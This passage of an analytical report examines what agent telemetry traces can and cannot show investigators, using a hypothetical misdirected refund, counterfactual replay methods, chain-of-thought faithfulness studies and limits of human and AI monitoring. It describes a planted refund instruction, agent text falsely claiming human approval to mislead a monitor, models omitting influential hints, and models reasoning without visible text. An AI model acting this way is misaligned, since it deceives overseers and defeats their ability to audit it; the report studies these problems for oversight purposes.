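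People could read only a tiny fraction of the traces, so software would have to choose which ones they saw. A simple search could find refunds to the wrong account. For vaguer problems, such as an agent that pressures elderly customers, the authority could use an AI model. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having the model read all the text would cost about $21,000 a day, or $7.5 million a year, which is small compared with the audit trail's budget.

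But if the model flagged just 1% of the traces, the authority would need over 1,000 people to check the 100,000 flagged each day. Text inside a trace could also mislead the model, for instance if a firm's agent wrote that a human had already approved everything. An authority with 20 analysts could check fewer than 2,000 traces a day, so it would have to decide in advance which actions mattered most, such as payments above a certain size or loan refusals, and leave the rest with the firms.

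## What even a complete trace cannot show

Even if every firm recorded everything its agents did, nobody altered the records, and authorities had the staff to read them, an investigator could still be unable to tell why the refund went to the wrong account. The trace would contain both account numbers, the retailer's instructions, the model's reply and the payment to 7730, so the investigator could reconstruct what happened in all 6.4 seconds but not why.

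### What would have happened otherwise

A trace records the order of an agent's steps, but not what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. An investigator needs to know both to say that a step caused an outcome, such as a refund.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar example. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carried out a decision made one step earlier, but it looks like the cause because that is when the money leaves. Finding the cause is harder still in longer tasks, because an agent can fail silently and an early bad decision may show only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

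Asking another language model to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the bad outcome doesn't work well. The best accuracy on a 2025 benchmark Shah cites was about 14%. Newer models may do better, but their answers would still be guesses about runs that never happened. Shah's alternative is to return to a step, have the agent choose again and continue to the end, and repeat this many times to measure how often the bad outcome recurs.

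Mahale shows how such a test can mislead, using a constructed chain of four steps whose true causes are known in advance:

- Step 0 is a coin toss, worth 0 or 1, that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also worth 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

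The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under investigation both were 1, so the outcome was 1. To score a step, Mahale redraws it many times and subtracts the original outcome from the new average. The scores depend on how the later steps behave during these reruns:

| Step | Score if later steps draw afresh | Score if later steps reuse their original random draws |
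| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no effect | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, no effect | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random draws, rerunning the chain from step 0 also redraws the retrieval, which comes later. The retrieval is then 0 half the time, and the average outcome falls to 0.5, just as it does when Mahale redraws the retrieval itself. Step 0 does nothing, so it should not get the same score as the retrieval, the step that matters most, but Mahale proves that it does on every run of the chain. Reusing the original random draws fixes this because step 0 no longer affects later steps. It then scores exactly zero, while the retrieval still scores −0.50.

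But fixed randomness can also hide the real cause. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval, so a retrieval of 1 gives a tool call of 0 and a retrieval of 0 gives a tool call of 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval scores exactly zero even though it is the decisive step. If Mahale holds the tool call fixed and redraws only the retrieval, the average outcome changes by 0.25. The reversal normally cancels this effect. An investigator who read zero as "harmless" would wrongly rule out the retrieval, and more reruns wouldn't correct the mistake.

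The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call count equally towards the outcome. Mahale chose that setting as the worst case, and the exact zeros disappeared at the five other settings tried. The chain is also constructed from coin tosses rather than taken from a deployed system. Mahale published a plan for testing real traces but had no live pipeline to run it on, so nobody knows how often real agents produce misleading zeros.

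Even sound tests can identify different causes. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which choosing again would still clearly change the outcome. On Mahale's chain, it picked the tool call in all 60 runs tested, while Mahale's scores, calculated with fixed randomness, pointed to the retrieval in 52 of them. A firm that reports "the cause" of an incident should say whether it means the step where the outcome became inevitable, which Shah's rule finds, or the step that made the difference, which Mahale's scores find.

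### What a rerun needs

To run such a test on the refund, an investigator would need several things that ordinary telemetry mostly lacks:

| What the record needs | Why | What ordinary telemetry has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The random draws behind the model's choices | Later steps have to reuse them | At most a seed |
| The probabilities of the words the model could have chosen | They keep a rerun close to the original once the text starts to differ | Nothing |
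| Exact versions of the model, serving software and chips | The same input can give different text on a different setup | Usually the model's version |
| What outside systems contained when the agent read them | A clerk may since have corrected the order record | The tool's result, if content capture is on |
| Which tools are safe to run again | A rerun must not pay out another €180 | Nothing |

A seed isn't enough because hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero. The model gave 80 different answers, which first differed at the 103rd token. They varied because servers process requests in groups whose size changes with demand. Software that kept group size from affecting the results made all 1,000 answers identical, but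 a retailer that rents its model can't choose what software the model company runs.

Saved copies of an agent's state can also be subtly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed that some departed from the original run. They did so in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the position in the stream of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The tasks' final results were the same either way, so it isn't clear how much such differences matter in practice.

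Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with a rerun, and report how closely their reruns match the original. A better record standard would help with this. According to Mahale, most observability tools record enough to put the steps in order but not enough to rerun them. Developers can make the random draws repeatable at no cost if they plan for it, but they can't do so afterwards. Storing the probabilities is the main expense. No firm has yet tried Mahale's full list of requirements.

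The retailer could run a cruder test. It could copy the agent, replace the payment tool with a fake one, and run the buyer's request 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the accounts labelled. If the model chose 7730 in 40 of the unlabelled runs and one of the labelled runs, the missing labels would very probably be a cause of such mistakes. That result would be enough to decide what to fix, but it wouldn't prove what happened to this buyer, and a court would apply its own test of causation.

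### Why the model chose the account

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text too, and it may not describe what led to the choice, even if an investigator finds a plausible reason in the trace, such as "the parcel went to the recipient, so the refund should too". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls reasoning text faithful only if its steps influence the answer, the answer depends on them, no critical factor is missing and the reasoning is sound. The paper warns that text can be persuasive without meeting this standard.

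Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. In a 2025 study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

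Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which invite them to agree with someone else's answer, only 53.9% of the time. That is a concern for customer-service agents, because customers constantly tell them what they want. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A trace that keeps only the answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements, and OpenTelemetry's conventions have no separate field for the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

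Planted hints may also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models without hints by asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for some production models but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on. This test and the hint tests measure different failures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that reasoning models rarely argue for both sides of a contradiction but often leave out something that influenced them.

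Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, consider complete faithfulness too strict a test, and hard or impossible to measure. A model multiplying two long numbers may leave out that 2 × 2 is 4, but a reader can still follow the working. They prefer to test monitorability, meaning whether a reader can tell from the text what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning text did substantially better than one that was given only actions and final outputs. Asking the model follow-up questions improved monitoring further.

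For the refund, the reasoning text may be less informative than these averages suggest, because choosing between two account numbers takes very little reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and keeps writing.

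The text of a model's reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In November, Pachocki (2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training increase a model's control over the text. Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

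In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down doesn't need to record why it picked an account, though the maths tests don't show that deployed agents conceal their reasons.

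A standard field for reasoning text would therefore be useful as a source of leads. To check a lead, an investigator could change the input and rerun the model, or examine the model's internal workings. The second option requires access that most investigators don't have, and its methods are immature. In a separate study of such methods, Mahale compared pairs of defensible analyses and found that a claim about a model's internal circuits flipped in 73.2% of them. No known method gives a full and reliable account of why a large model produced a particular answer.

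### What happened before the run

The refund trace starts when the customer's message arrives, but part of the reason for the refund may date from years earlier. Suppose the model company trained its model on support conversations from shops that always refund whoever received the goods. The trace might identify the model's version, but it wouldn't contain those conversations. It would show that no program compared the two accounts before the payment, but not whether a manager had dropped that check to launch the agent before Christmas.

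Training affects how informative a model's reasoning text is. In Young's tests, training method and model family were better predictors of how often a model acknowledged hints than its size was. An investigator who trusts the reasoning text from one company's model can't assume that another's is equally informative.

A telemetry standard can help only by pointing to the right documents through exact version numbers. The documents have to come from elsewhere. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require technical documentation that explains how the software's components feed into one another. Mahale notes that this gives a diagram of the system in general, while an investigator also needs to know how the components interacted on one occasion. The investigator would therefore need both the documentation and the trace. Zhao points out, however, that NIST's draft documentation templates from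 July 2026 cover data sets and models but leave whole systems to future work, so they have no obvious place for the retailer's missing check.

Testing can show that a model has a habit without showing where the habit came from. An investigator could give the model several hundred invented gift returns and count how often it favours the recipient. If the model company had kept the version from before its last round of training, running the same test on both versions could show whether that round introduced the habit. Finding out which training conversations were responsible would be much harder. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them, which would cost far too much for an ordinary investigation.

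### What a click meant, and what came of it

Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve refunds above €100, and the trace shows that a manager clicked "approve" two seconds before the payment. Zhao stresses that such a record doesn't show what the person understood. Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but a log of clicks isn't evidence of either. Solozobov similarly argues that when a person overrides a system's decision, trace data can't distinguish a real judgment from a ceremonial one.

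Patterns in the trace can raise suspicion. A manager who approved 200 refunds in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and probably didn't compare the accounts. The retailer could test this better by occasionally inserting a fake refund with the wrong account and counting how many its managers reject. That would measure oversight directly, and no change to the logging format could replace it.

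An agent that books travel through a browser may record that it pressed "confirm" and that a new page loaded, but not whether that page was a receipt, a request for more details or an advert for insurance. A better standard would help by requiring the agent's software to record any booking number it receives, which an investigator could check with the airline.

Some rules depend on what a message means, so the fields recorded in a trace can't settle whether an agent followed them. Zhao's example is a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information". An email about "the only dentist in the village" contains no name or number that a program could search for, but everyone in the village knows who it is. A person or another model has to read the email and judge whether it breaks the policy, and different judges may disagree. The people involved in an incident may disagree too. Pustozerova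 and colleagues warn that there may be no single truth about what happened between a person and an agent. The recipient of the coffee machine might think that whoever returns a present should get the money, while the buyer sees only that €180 is missing.

The consequences of a decision may also lie outside the trace. For example, the buyer might go overdrawn a week later and pay a fee. Solozobov notes that outcomes can take months to appear, and sometimes never do. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Solozobov suggests checking, without waiting for outcomes, whether records are complete enough to reconstruct decisions, and watching for changes such as a sudden fall in the number of overrides. These are sensible ways to notice that oversight is weakening, but they don't reveal who was harmed.

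To learn how an agent's decisions turned out, a regulator would need outcome data such as complaints, bank records or follow-up surveys. A decision ID in the trace would make it much easier to connect these to what the agent did. Refused loans have no repayment record to collect, so a bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its agent would have refused and see how many repay.

### Harm that no single trace contains

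Suppose ten employers use agents to screen job applicants, and each agent wrongly rejects one qualified person in five. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in five. Each employer's records would show the same 20% error rate in both cases, but in the second case some qualified people could hardly find work.

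A standard field for the model's name would show that the employers used the same model, but not whether they had rejected the same people. Finding that out would require matching applicants across employers, with all the privacy problems of a central store. Researchers could instead send the same invented applications to many employers, a method they already use to detect discrimination in hiring. Surveys of job seekers could also reveal whether some people were being turned down everywhere.

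Agents can also cause harm together even when each does what its owner wanted. Imagine that 100,000 customers of one bank have told their agents to move their savings if the bank looks unsafe. A false rumour appears, and within minutes the agents empty the bank. Each trace shows a customer's instruction, a news search and a successful transfer. Only someone who can see many of the transactions at once can see the harm, as with the pricing agents that learn to raise prices together.

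Better records of messages between agents would help with some of these cases, but not the bank run, where the agents never exchanged a message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes research on more than 1,600 traces in which coordination failures were as harmful as a single model's errors. Those agents worked together in the same systems, so researchers could read all the traces. When agents belong to unrelated owners, the evidence is spread across many firms. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the firms' clocks may disagree, making it hard to tell which agent acted first.

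The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Mahale notes that a provider's monitoring plan for a high-risk system must, where relevant, include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. But each provider sees only its own side of those interactions. Authorities that already monitor a whole market, such as a central bank that tracks deposits, are better placed to notice the result. Shared identifiers and accurate timestamps in traces would then help them work out how it happened.

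Simulations could give some warning by letting thousands of copies of an agent react to the same rumour. But they cover only the situations somebody thinks to simulate, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an agent incident may never have existed during testing. No known method reliably warns of interactions that nobody has imagined.

### Agents that emit nothing

All the records discussed so far exist because somebody's software wrote them. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, write a short program that lets it use tools, and leave out the tracing. No model company then has a copy of the conversation, and no monitoring vendor receives any spans. The 12 models in Young's study range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The largest need a rack of expensive chips, but the smallest can run on a good home computer.

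Some of these agents will belong to people who never thought about keeping records, such as a small shop owner who built a refund agent over a weekend. A better standard could reach many of them if the free tools for building agents recorded a few important actions by default. Surveys could estimate how many firms run agents without telemetry, which telemetry itself can't do.

Recording by default won't help against someone who uses an agent for fraud, because they can turn it off with one line of code. The best evidence would be the records of the banks, mail providers and websites that the agent has to use. These may show a suspicious payment without showing that an agent made it, since a fast script or a patient person can produce the same entries. Investigators could still trace the money and, with a warrant, search the computer, as they would in other fraud cases. It may not matter much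 to such a case whether an agent was involved.

An agent that interacts with nothing outside its owner's computer is the hardest to detect. A landlord could have one read and rank 60 rental applications on a laptop, then personally phone the top three applicants. No outside system would record the agent, and no known instrument would reliably reveal it. If a rejected applicant complained of discrimination, an authority could compare the applicants the landlord accepted and rejected over several years. The authority might establish that the landlord had discriminated without learning that an agent had ranked the applicants.
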